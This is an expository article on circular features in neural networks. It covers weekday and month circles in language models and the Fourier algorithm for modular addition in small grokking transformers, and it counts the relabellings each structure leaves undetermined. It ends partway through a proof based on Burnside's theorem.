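# How much content the geometry fixes in circular features for weekdays, months and modular arithmetic

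## Circular features and the question of what they represent

A circular feature is a two-dimensional part of a neural network's internal vectors in which the members of a cyclic set, such as the seven weekdays, lie in order around a circle. Language models form circular features for weekdays and months. Small networks trained on modular addition form them for numbers. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. In both cases the circles appear during training without anyone designing them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circular features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days and months in calendar order.

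A circle of evenly spaced points looks the same when it is rotated by a whole number of positions or reflected, so its shape can't determine which point is Monday or which direction is forward in time. If a model's circle represents the week, something besides its shape must determine both.

### From words to points

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary such as words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Weekdays are convenient to study because each of the seven names is a single token in the three models that Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

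During training, the network learns a list of d numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. Each embedding is a point in d-dimensional space, so we can measure distances between tokens. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) write the embeddings for a vocabulary of V tokens as a matrix **W** with V rows and d columns, where row *i* is the embedding of token *i*.

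In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the embedding is only the starting value of a token's internal vector. Each layer in a stack then adds something to the vector, based partly on earlier tokens in the text, so the token has an internal vector at every layer. After the last layer, the network compares the result with a second set of vectors, the unembedding, to score each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

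"Monday" has one embedding but many internal vectors, which vary with the layer and the sentence. To get one point per day, Gupta and colleagues averaged these vectors over template sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

These points can't be plotted directly, because even a small transformer may use more than a thousand dimensions. Researchers therefore project them onto a plane by choosing two perpendicular unit vectors **u** and **v** and plotting every vector **x** at (**u**·**x**, **v**·**x**). The choice of directions matters because a circle can look round in one projection and straight in another, just as a hoop's shadow flattens to a line when the light strikes it edge-on.

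The usual way to choose is principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues usually saw the circles best in the second and third of these directions. The first tracked an overall intensity that showed up as the circle's radius, so the full figure is closer to a cone. An ideal circle for a set of n members puts member k at

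(r cos(2πk/n), r sin(2πk/n)), for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1,

which for n = 7 leaves about 51 degrees between one day and the next.

A check by Gupta and colleagues counts against the possibility that the circle came from a lucky choice of projection. They took the seven averaged vectors in the full space and looked for the shortest closed route through all of them. Of the 360 possible routes, the shortest visited the days in calendar order. However, a closed route has the same length from any starting day and in either direction, so this check does not identify a first day or a direction around the circle.

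The same paper also reports that ordinary text does not systematically produce vectors between neighbouring days. It interprets the circle as seven separate points, which suits the problem here because that problem concerns a finite set of points and a finite set of names.

### Maps and a blank clock face

The standard way to explain how an arrangement of points could represent a week is to compare it with a map. As Artiga points out in *Understanding Structural Representations*, a traveller who uses a map to go from Paris to Berlin relies both on each dot standing for a city and on the dots' relative positions, which show how the cities lie relative to one another. Philosophers call this kind of representation structural. Artiga roughly defines a structural representation as a mechanism that accomplishes some task by using a correspondence between the structure of its own states and the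 structure of what it deals with.

The relations between internal states can differ in kind from the relations they correspond to in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular location. Strong connections between these cells correspond to adjacency between places. In a weekday circle, closeness between vectors would correspond to closeness in the calendar. Structural content is whatever an internal state represents because of such a match.

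Artiga states the match exactly. Take a set of internal states with a relation V among them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H. There is a structural correspondence if some function f carries the states onto the things in such a way that

V(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

If f also pairs each state with a different thing, f is an isomorphism. For the weekday circle, V could be "is next to on the circle" and H could be "is the day before or after".

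The definition asks only that some such f exist. Nothing in it stops there from being several.

A clock face with no hands or numerals, only twelve evenly spaced marks, can be paired with the hours in several ways that keep neighbouring hours on neighbouring marks. The familiar pairing puts 12 at the top, but shifting every hour one mark along or running the hours in the opposite direction fits just as well. Each such turn or flip is an automorphism of the clock face, a relabelling of its marks that preserves every relation among them.

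The blank clock face has twenty-four equally good pairings of marks with hours, one for each of its automorphisms. Given one correct pairing f, applying any automorphism and then f also gives a correct pairing. Conversely, if f and g are both correct, going from each mark to its hour by f, and from that hour back to a mark by g, is an automorphism.

Most maps do not have this ambiguity. A reader with a table of distances could restore the names to an unlabelled road map of Europe, because the cities are irregularly placed and no two have the same pattern of distances to the rest. The only automorphism of such a map leaves every city where it is. Regularity causes the ambiguity, and circular features are regular, or nearly so. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) make the corresponding point about months in algebraic terms: the months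 match the elements of the cyclic group of order twelve (the numbers 0 to 11 with clock-face addition) only after someone has chosen a base point, a month to count as 0.

The number of automorphisms also depends on which relations they must preserve. Flipping a clock face preserves "next to" but not "one hour later than", because the flip turns later into earlier. Any claim about how much a circle leaves undetermined therefore needs to specify those relations.

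### Turning the axes and moving a token

In published plots of weekday circles, researchers colour or name each point according to the token that produced its vector. These labels come from outside the geometry. "Rotating the circle" underneath them can mean two quite different operations, which are easy to confuse.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why a change of coordinates makes no difference to a transformer. Every part of the network reads from or writes to the running internal vector through a matrix. One can therefore apply the same rotation to all the internal vectors and build the reverse rotation into the matrices that read them. This changes the numbers in the vectors without changing the network's outputs.

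They also tested this in a transformer with 200 million parameters. They replaced one standard normalising step, which treats some axes as special, with a version that does not, and then applied random rotations to the whole model. The rotations tended to worsen its predictions, but by far less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

In trained transformers, some individual coordinates take extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were wholly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training and treats each coordinate separately. But models they trained with random rotations built in performed essentially as well as ordinary ones. So training may favour certain axes without the network depending on them, and a change of axes still changes only the researcher's description.

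The other operation moves tokens by giving each weekday token the whole embedding of the following day, so that "Monday" gets Tuesday's vector and "Sunday" gets Monday's. Every other weight in the network stays the same. The seven points and the distances between them don't change, so a plot without labels would look exactly as before. But the network now processes "Monday" just as it used to process "Tuesday". A model that used to do weekday arithmetic correctly would now answer "Thursday" when asked for the day two days after Monday.

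The two operations differ in whether they rotate the rest of the network along with the points. Rotating everything together only changes the notation, but rotating the points alone changes the token assignment and therefore what the network does with a given word, so only this second change bears on content.

Engels and colleagues used a close variant of this second operation on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. While a model worked on a calendar sum, they moved its internal vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the output towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole vector did. Which point a day occupies therefore affects those models' answers, even though the unlabelled figure is the same throughout.

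### A circle without a clockwise direction

Plots are especially misleading about the flip, because the days run either clockwise or anticlockwise and this seems to show the direction of the week.

A flat circle in a space of three or more dimensions has no preferred side, so "clockwise" has a meaning only once someone picks a side to view it from. If a clock had a glass face and a glass back, its hands would go clockwise seen from the front and anticlockwise seen from behind. Within a plane, sliding and turning cannot lay a left-handed figure over its right-handed mirror image, but with a third dimension the figure can be turned over to match.

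A bent circle can still be rotated onto its mirror image if the space has enough dimensions. Storan and colleagues describe the months as lying on a saddle-shaped curve, which they compare to a Pringle crisp, and in three dimensions a bent loop can differ from its mirror image. But twelve points span at most eleven dimensions, and the transformer that Elhage and colleagues rotated has 1,280, so there is a spare dimension through which to turn the whole figure over.

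The software therefore sets whether the week runs clockwise or anticlockwise in a plot. Principal component analysis determines each direction of spread only up to its sign, because a line has no preferred end, and reversing one axis turns a clockwise week into an anticlockwise one. *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) illustrates this sign ambiguity with four correct plots of the Iris dataset, a standard set of flower measurements, that differ in which axes are reversed.

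A circle leaves even more freedom. The points of an ideal circle spread equally in every direction within their plane, so there is no widest direction for the method to find. *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations* (2026) explains that in such a case the data determine the plane but leave the axes within it arbitrary. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts this situation for cyclic words, whose directions of spread come in equal pairs, one following a cosine and the other a sine.

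The choice of software can also affect how the circle is plotted. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports that two widely used numerical packages, numpy and scipy, tend to return results that differ in sign or choice of axes for the same matrix. Two researchers could therefore plot the days of the week from the same network and get equally correct circles that run in opposite directions and place Monday at different angles.

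The circle can still have a direction relative to another part of the network. If a layer advances a date by one day by rotating vectors within the plane of the circle, the circle and that rotation together distinguish forwards from backwards.

### How many assignments fit

If we know the relations among the points of a circular feature but not which token each point came from, how many ways of assigning days, months or numbers to the points preserve those relations? And what excludes all but one of them? For the week, preserving adjacency on the circle reduces the 5,040 possible assignments to fourteen. This doesn't narrow down which day any single point represents, because each point is assigned each day in two of the fourteen.

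The question of what a circular feature represents is a small and unusually clean instance of an old philosophical problem. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a theory of content has to explain what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs. For weekdays, it has to explain what makes a point on the circle stand for Monday rather than Tuesday. Williams warns that an account based on structural correspondence alone would assign "radically indeterminate contents". Philosophers usually respond by also requiring that the system use the correspondence to succeed at some task.

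Several parts of a trained network could exclude the other thirteen ways of matching days to points. The embedding table maps each token to a point, and the unembedding maps vectors back to tokens. The layers in between may treat one direction around the circle as forwards. The network learns all of these from the training text, which may or may not treat the days alike.

A plot of a circular feature can't show what the feature represents, because the network may not use the structure that a researcher finds in it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

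This worry may apply to calendar circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle where it reads them in, but computes "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers. Computation outside the month circle may therefore largely determine which month the model outputs.

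## Counting the relabellings that preserve a week, a year or a modular sum

The "cyclic structure" of weekdays, months and the numbers in a modular sum can mean several structures with different automorphisms, such as a list of which days are neighbours, a list of which day follows which, or a full table of sums. If the only relation is "is a different day from", all 5,040 relabellings of the week preserve it.

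The counts below are textbook group theory and hold for any cycle of n members with n at least 3. The useful cases here are n = 7 for the week, n = 12 for the year and n = 113, a common modulus for small networks trained on modular addition. To write relabellings as formulas, we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, though any starting day would work. All arithmetic is modulo n. A relabelling is a function p that sends each number x to a number p(x), with no two numbers sent to the same one.

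### Neighbours and direction

Suppose first that a relabelling only has to keep neighbours next to each other. Monday can go to any of n places. Tuesday then has to go to one of the two places beside it. Wednesday is Tuesday's other neighbour, so it has one place left, and the same is true of each later day. That gives at most 2n relabellings. The n rotations p(x) = x + t and the n reflections p(x) = t − x all keep neighbours together, so there are exactly 2n. For the week there are seven of each, counting the rotation by zero steps.

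Any relabelling that preserves neighbours also preserves all the distances on the circle. Conrad proves in *Dihedral Groups* that a regular polygon with n corners has exactly 2n rigid motions, which are movements that preserve every distance and bring the polygon back onto itself. The proof uses the fact that each point of the polygon is determined by its distances to two adjacent corners, so knowing where those two corners go tells us where every other point goes.

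These 2n relabellings form the dihedral group. A group here is a collection of operations that includes the result of doing any two in succession and the operation that undoes each one. The automorphisms of any structure form a group. The order of operations matters in the dihedral group. Moving every day forward one step and then reflecting has the same effect as reflecting and then moving every day back one step.

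Suppose the relation is "comes next". A relabelling preserves it if p(x + 1) = p(x) + 1 for every x. If Monday goes to t, Tuesday has to go to t + 1, Wednesday to t + 2, and so on, which leaves only the n rotations. Reflections don't preserve the relation, just as they didn't preserve "one hour later than" on the clock face.

The lecture notes *Circulant Graphs* treat both relations as diagrams. The numbers 0 to n − 1 lie around a circle, and an arrow runs from each number to every number that is ahead of it by a step in a chosen set. "Comes next" uses only the step 1, and "is a neighbour of" uses 1 and −1. Every rotation preserves the diagram, whatever the steps. Reflections also preserve it if the set contains the opposite of each of its steps.

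A direction on a circle of days needs either a rule about the next day or a statement about three days at once, such as "starting from Monday, one reaches Wednesday before Saturday". "Later than" isn't enough, because on a circle every day is later than every other. Either way, the only relabellings that preserve the direction are the n rotations.

### Addition with one set of labels

In a modular sum such as 5 + 4 = 2, the inputs and the answer come from the same set of numbers. Suppose they also share one labelling, so that a relabelling which turns 5 into 2 does so wherever 5 occurs. Such a relabelling preserves addition if p(a) + p(b) = p(a + b) for every a and b. Here is what three relabellings modulo 7 do to 5 + 4 = 2:

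- Reflection, p(x) = −x, turns 5 into 2, 4 into 3 and 2 into 5. The result is 2 + 3 = 5, which is true.
- Multiplying by 3 turns 5 into 1, 4 into 5 and 2 into 6. The result is 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true.
- Moving every number up by one gives 6 + 5 = 3, which is false, since 6 + 5 is 4 modulo 7.

The shift fails because it adds one twice on the left and only once on the right. Every other rotation fails for the same reason, except the one that moves nothing.

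A relabelling that preserves one sum may not preserve the whole table, but the complete list of those that do is easy to derive. Setting a and b to 0 in p(a) + p(b) = p(a + b) gives p(0) + p(0) = p(0), so p(0) = 0. If p(1) = m, then p(2) = p(1) + p(1) = 2m, p(3) = 3m, and in general p(x) = mx. The only candidates are therefore multiplications by a fixed number.

Multiplying by m modulo n sends two different numbers to the same place exactly when m and n share a factor greater than 1. Modulo 12, for example, multiplying by 3 sends both 0 and 4 to 0. The relabellings that preserve addition are therefore exactly the multipliers, meaning multiplications by a number that shares no factor greater than 1 with n. Conrad's *Semidirect Products* gives this as the standard description of the automorphisms of addition modulo n. Benedetto's *Group Automorphisms* (2025) sketches a proof based on the fact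 that a relabelling must send 1 to a number that, like 1, reaches every other number when added to itself repeatedly.

Modulo 7 there are six multipliers, the numbers 1 to 6. Modulo 12 there are only four (1, 5, 7 and 11), even though the cycle is longer. Modulo 113 there are 112, because 113 is prime.

Which numbers can be identified from the addition table alone also depends on n. Every multiplier leaves 0 fixed. Modulo 7 or 113, some multiplier takes any given non-zero number to any other, so only 0 can be identified. Modulo 12, the number 6 can be identified too, because it is the only non-zero number that gives 0 when added to itself. The remaining ten numbers fall into groups whose members can be exchanged: 1, 5, 7 and 11; 2 and 10; 3 and 9; and 4 and 8.

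Multipliers can greatly rearrange the circle. Tripling modulo 7 sends the neighbours 0 and 1 to 0 and 3, which are not neighbours. An addition table doesn't determine which numbers are neighbours, because neighbours differ by 1 and nothing in the table shows which symbol is 1. The number 3 would serve equally well as the step between neighbours, since adding it repeatedly also reaches every number, in the order 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, 0.

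The count of six modulo 7 assumes that inputs and answers share one labelling. If answers had their own labels, we could also raise both inputs by one and the answer by two, so that 5 + 4 = 2 would become 6 + 5 = 4, which is also true. Allowing separate labels raises the count to 42. This matters for trained modular-addition networks, which can use one set of vectors to read numbers in and another to score answers.

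### Days and numbers of days

"Two days after Monday is Wednesday" looks like the sum 0 + 2 = 2. The difference is that Monday and Wednesday are days, whereas "two" is a number of days, so relabelling the days need not change the number words. If the number words keep their meaning, a relabelling of the days preserves the calendar facts when

p(d + k) = p(d) + k for every day d and every number k.

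A relabelling that preserves "comes next" also preserves "k steps after" for every larger k, because larger steps repeat the single step. Only the n rotations of an n-item cycle do this. Moving every day forward by one turns "two days after Monday is Wednesday" into "two days after Tuesday is Thursday", which is true. Reflecting the week around Monday swaps Wednesday with Saturday and gives "two days after Monday is Saturday", which is false.

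Changing the number words as well can make the reflected sentence true. Replacing "two" with "five" gives "five days after Monday is Saturday". Tripling works the same way. Wednesday becomes Sunday, "two" becomes "six", and six days after Monday is Sunday.

To count all such combinations, let q be the relabelling of the number words, which run from zero to n − 1 because nine days after Monday is the same weekday as two days after it. The condition is now p(d + k) = p(d) + q(k). Setting d = 0 gives q(k) = p(k) − p(0). Putting this back into the condition gives q(d + k) = q(d) + q(k), so q preserves addition and has to be a multiplier. The days therefore follow the rule

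p(d) = md + t,

where m is a multiplier and t is any number from 0 to n − 1. There are n choices of t for each m, which makes 7 × 6 = 42 relabellings for the week, 12 × 4 = 48 for the year and 113 × 112 = 12,656 for the largest case. Conrad builds this same group, called the affine group, out of the shifts and the multipliers. They do not combine independently: shifting by one and then tripling gives 3x + 3, but tripling first gives 3x + 1.

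Ordinary language fixes which number each number word means, because "two" also occurs in "two apples" and "two o'clock". A network trained only on calendar sums, with arbitrary symbols for the numbers, would have no such evidence from other uses.

### Why a week has no zero

Rotations preserve calendar sums but not modular addition, because no day plays the role that zero plays among the numbers. Adding zero leaves every number unchanged, so someone with an addition table in unfamiliar symbols could still identify zero by looking for the row that repeats the column headings.

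No day of the week plays the part of zero, because one cannot add days such as Monday and Thursday together. Subtracting Monday from Thursday gives three days, which is not itself a day of the week, and adding three days to Monday gives Thursday. The numbers of days form a group, with "zero days" as its zero, and this group shifts the days of the week.

Mathematicians call a set of this kind a torsor. Storan and colleagues' definition requires that, for any two members of the set, exactly one element of the group carries the first to the second. For any two days of the week, exactly one shift of zero to six days leads from the first to the second. Numbering the days or months requires choosing a base point, but Storan and colleagues prove that this choice doesn't affect the embeddings their theory predicts. A model that handles calendar sums as ordinary addition, as Llama-3.1-8B does, must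 still number the days or months, and "k days after d" doesn't determine where that numbering should begin.

A torsor can also be described without numbers. *Torsors as proportion spaces* (Baker, 2023) starts from the relation "a is to b as c is to d" and recovers the group from it. Its examples include the dates of an endless calendar and the twelve notes of the chromatic scale. For weekdays, Monday is to Wednesday as Thursday is to Saturday, because each pair lies two days apart. Tripling the day numbers turns this into "Monday is to Sunday as Wednesday is to Tuesday", which is also true because each step is six days. All 42 relabellings of the form md + t preserve these proportions.

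Baker illustrates the extra freedom with the circle of fifths. A musician can number the notes by half-steps, starting C, C sharp, D, or by fifths, starting C, G, D. A fifth is seven half-steps, and 7 is a multiplier modulo 12, so both numberings give the same proportions among the notes. Proportions alone therefore don't determine which member counts as zero or how large a step counts as one. Number words with fixed meanings determine the size of the step but not the zero, which is why they reduce the week's 42 relabellings to seven.

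Further facts may supply a zero that the original relations lacked. Physicists once thought they could measure only differences in temperature, until they discovered absolute zero. A convention that the week begins on Monday would also single out a day, but it would be separate from the relation "k days after d".

### Combining the relations

Each relation has a list of relabellings that preserve it. A relabelling preserves two relations together only if it is on both lists. The table gives the size of each list.

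| What the relabelling has to preserve | Relabellings that do | n = 7 | n = 12 | n = 113 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neighbours, or distances on the circle | x + t and t − x | 14 | 24 | 226 |
| "Comes next" | x + t | 7 | 12 | 113 |
| Addition, with one labelling for inputs and outputs | mx | 6 | 4 | 112 |
| "k days after d", number words fixed | x + t | 7 | 12 | 113 |
| "k days after d", number words free | mx + t | 42 | 48 | 12,656 |
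| Distances and addition | x and −x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Comes next" and addition | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only two relabellings of a circle of numbers preserve both distances and addition. Preserving distances allows only rotations and reflections. Preserving addition requires 0 to stay where it is, so the only options left are the identity, which moves nothing, and the reflection p(x) = −x. Modulo 113, the numbers 1 and 112 can still change places, but only if 2 changes places with 111, 3 with 110 and so on.

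Distances and modular addition fix where zero is but not which way the numbers run, so a direction has to come from outside these relations. Weekdays have the opposite ambiguity. The relation "K days after d", with fixed number words, excludes every reflection, but all seven rotations remain, even when the distances are added. This fixes which way the days run but not where any particular day is, so a starting point has to come from elsewhere.

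The addition table identifies 0, and "comes next" supplies the direction, so the number after 0 has to be 1, the one after that 2, and so on around the cycle. The only relabelling that preserves both the table and "comes next" is therefore the identity.

Naming one member can be enough to identify all the others, but sometimes it matters which one is named. If we know which day follows which, naming one weekday identifies the other six. If we know only the distances between days, naming one leaves two possible assignments, which are mirror images of each other, and naming a second is enough to choose between them. With months, naming January and July would not be enough, because they sit opposite each other and the reflection through both leaves them in place. For addition tables, whether the choice matters depends on the modulus. Modulo 7, naming any number other than 0 identifies the rest.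 Modulo 12, naming 1 identifies the rest, but naming 3 leaves two possible multipliers, 1 and 5, and naming 6 leaves all four.

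## Modular addition in small transformers

The addition table modulo 113 identifies only the number 0, because 112 relabellings of the numbers preserve the table and 0 is the only number they all leave fixed. A network that has learned the table also has a vector for each number and a method for combining those vectors, and these might identify the other numbers. Small transformers are a good test case because researchers have worked out in detail how they add.

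### Learning a table of arbitrary symbols

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a single token with no visible digits, so nothing in the input marked 14 as close to 15. They trained each network on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku.

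The operation that a network in this position is learning is itself ambiguous. Power and colleagues point out that, for a prime p, addition modulo p − 1 has the same table as multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo p, once the symbols are renamed. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Replacing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with these numbers, in order, turns the sum 2 + 3 = 5 modulo 6 into the product 2 × 6 = 5 modulo 7.

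The paper is best known for finding that a network can start to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation "grokking". In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving unseen equations until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

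Generalisation depends on the table having a pattern that the network can find. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised their training examples, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Of the training methods the researchers compared, weight decay helped generalisation most. It steadily shrinks a network's weights during training.

### From memorising to generalising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. Their main example is a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores all 113 possible answers at the equals sign. The embedding has 128 dimensions. Four attention heads, which move information between tokens, bring the two numbers together, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result. The researchers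 trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training sums. The circular features it later used for addition formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Nanda and colleagues detected this by deleting the circles' contribution from the output scores and measuring the error on the training sums. That error rose throughout the period, so the network was relying more and more on the circles even for sums it had already memorised. Weight decay removed the memorised answers only after pass 9,400, and accuracy on unseen sums then jumped to nearly 100%.

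The jump therefore came after the network had formed its general method. The networks never generalised without weight decay or other regularisation. When trained on 60% or more of the table, they generalised straight away. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration that measurements inside a network can track an ability before it appears in behaviour. It also describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one that uses its weights more efficiently.

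### Adding angles

The trained network represents each number as a position on several circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, the number of times it goes round as the numbers run once from 0 to 112 and back to 0. On that circle the number x sits at the angle 2πkx/113. Writing w for 2πk/113, the network adds a and b as follows:

1. The embedding turns the tokens a and b into the coordinates cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
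2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these coordinates and combine the products into the coordinates of a + b:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The unembedding has its own circle of possible answers. It compares the result with each answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds these comparisons over all its frequencies, with a positive weight α for each, to get the score for c:

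   score(c) = Σ α cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c = a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The method needs no separate step to wrap around to 0 after 112, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it began.

At frequency 14, on a circle divided into 113 equal positions, the number 3 is at position 14 × 3 = 42 and 5 is at position 14 × 5 = 70. Adding these positions gives 112, which is the position of 3 + 5 = 8.

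This circle alone would give the wrong answers 0 and 16 a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, however, both get −0.990. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network uses several frequencies because their cosines add up at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. With equal weights on the network's five frequencies, the correct answer, 8, would score 5, while 0 and 16 would each score only about 1.4.

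The multiplication in step 2 is the hardest part for a network built mainly from additions. Attention provides it, because a head multiplies the information it takes from each token by that token's attention weight. In two of the four heads, both factors were close to sine and cosine waves of a single frequency, so their product contained the terms required for step 2. The other two heads seemed only to strengthen the circles.

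### Evidence that the network uses the circles

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in their main network. The embedding also contained a sixth frequency, but later parts of the network hardly used it. Frequencies k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so there are only 56 distinct frequencies.

The formula for the score, with one fitted weight for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The researchers removed frequencies from those scores one at a time. Removing any of the five raised the error sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

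A further test split the neurons' output into the part within ten directions, a sine and a cosine direction for each of five frequencies, and the part outside them. Keeping only the first part halved the network's error, while keeping only the second made the network do worse than uniform guessing. These interventions show that the network uses the circles to add.

Later work has found the same ingredients in quite different networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each neuron converged to one frequency in a network without attention trained on addition modulo 23. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with up to four layers, with and without attention. The number of frequencies in these networks grew roughly with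 the logarithm of the modulus. Some of the networks, however, combined the two inputs by a different method.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to take pictures of two letters and draw the letter for their sum modulo 23, with A to W standing for 0 to 22. It grokked too, and its internal vectors contained the products in step 2 at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9.

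### Relabelling the inputs and the answers

This method can't distinguish a labelling of the numbers from one that replaces each number with its negative modulo 113. Negating a, b and c in the score formula turns a + b − c into −(a + b − c), and a cosine stays the same when its angle changes sign, so every score is unchanged. For example, −3, −5 and −8 are 110, 108 and 105 modulo 113, so the answer 8 gets the same score for 3 + 5 as the answer 105 gets for 110 + 108.

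Suppose we gave every token the embedding and unembedding vectors of its negative, so that 14 exchanged both vectors with 99. A network that followed the formula exactly would give every answer the same score as before.

Rotating all the tokens by the same amount would cause errors. If every token received the embedding and unembedding vectors of the number after it, 3 and 5 would enter the network with the vectors that used to belong to 4 and 6. The network would compute 10, but the unembedding vector for 10 would now belong to the token 9, so it would answer 9 to 3 + 5. In the formula, adding t to a, b and c changes a + b − c to a + b − c + t, so a wrong answer gets the highest score unless t is 0.

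However, the network of Nanda and colleagues has separate embedding and unembedding tables, so the inputs and answers can move by different amounts. Suppose each input token takes the vector of the next number, and each answer takes the vector of the number two higher. The network again computes 10 for 3 + 5, but the vector that belonged to 10 now belongs to the answer 8, so the output is correct.

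The same holds for every other sum, even if the formula isn't exact, because the weights between the two tables don't change. Any network with separate tables that answers every sum correctly will still do so after this change. Yet the vector that belonged to input 14 now belongs to 13. The input vectors and the distances between them are also unchanged, so we can't tell from those distances or the network's correct answers which of the two assignments it has. To tell them apart, we also have to look at how the answer tokens are assigned.

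### Neighbours on a circle are not neighbours in counting

On the frequency-14 circle, consecutive numbers are 14 positions apart, or about 45 degrees. Numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other, because 14 × 8 = 112 positions is one short of a full turn. For example, the neighbours of 14 are 6 and 22, while 13 and 15 are each 14 positions away.

Each of the other four circles has its own order:

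| Frequency | Angle from one number to the next | Difference between neighbours on the circle | Neighbours of 14 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 14 | 44.6° | 8 | 6 and 22 |
| 35 | 111.5° | 42 | 56 and 85 |
| 41 | 130.6° | 11 | 3 and 25 |
| 42 | 133.8° | 35 | 49 and 92 |
| 52 | 165.7° | 50 | 64 and 77 |

None of the five circles puts 14 next to 13 or 15, so the numbers around each circle are not in counting order, as the hours on a clock are.

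Power and colleagues had already published a plot of this kind. In it, lines between numbers that differ by 8 trace a loop through their network's output vectors for modular addition. Modulo 97, this order fits a circle of frequency 12, because 12 × 8 = 96 is one less than 97, so adding 8 moves a number one step around the circle.

We can always renumber the tokens so that one chosen circle runs in counting order. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of renumbering to compare neurons of different frequencies. Multiplying every number by 14 turns frequency 14 into frequency 1, but it turns the other four frequencies into 54, 11, 3 and 36, so those circles still don't run in counting order. Multiplying by 14 also preserves the addition table, so modular addition gives no reason to prefer the original numbering.

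### Five circles leave 226 relabellings

The frequency-14 circle alone has 226 distance-preserving relabellings (113 rotations and 113 reflections). Adding more circles does not reduce that number, because each has the same rotations and reflections.

Adding circles can even increase the number of relabellings that preserve distances. For example, if two circles of equal radius have frequencies 14 and 16, multiplying every number by 15 exchanges them, since 15 × 14 = −16 and 15 × 16 = 14 modulo 113. The distances across both circles together stay the same, and the number of relabellings rises to 452. If a network used all 56 frequencies with equal radii, all its numbers would be equally far apart, so every relabelling would preserve the distances. The network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 is fairly close to this extreme, as its neurons cover all 11 frequencies with similar strengths.

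Nanda and colleagues do not count these relabellings for their network. The following proof is an original calculation that combines their five frequencies with a known theorem. It treats the embedding as five perfect circles, whose radii r may differ, and it ignores everything else in the vectors. The squared distance between the numbers x and y is then

Σ 2r²(1 − cos(2πk(x − y)/113)),

summed over the five frequencies k. Only the difference x − y matters, and its sign doesn't, so all 226 rotations and reflections preserve the distances. The proof has to show that nothing else does.

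The first step is to show that any such relabelling has the form p(x) = mx + t. This step uses a theorem about permutation groups of prime degree, which are groups of relabellings of a prime number of members. If such a group contains all the rotations, then either it can carry any ordered pair of different members to any other such pair, or all its relabellings have the form mx + t. *Permutation groups containing a regular abelian subgroup* (2017) traces the theorem to William Burnside in 1901.

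The 113 numbers can't all be equally far apart, because that would take 112 dimensions and five circles span only ten. Distance-preserving relabellings therefore can't carry every pair to every other pair, so they all have the form mx + t.

Müller (2018), in *Permutation groups of prime degree, a quick proof of Burnside's theorem*, gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. He proves that a relabelling has this form if it preserves a set of differences that contains some but not all of the non-zero differences. The differences between the closest pairs of numbers form such a set.

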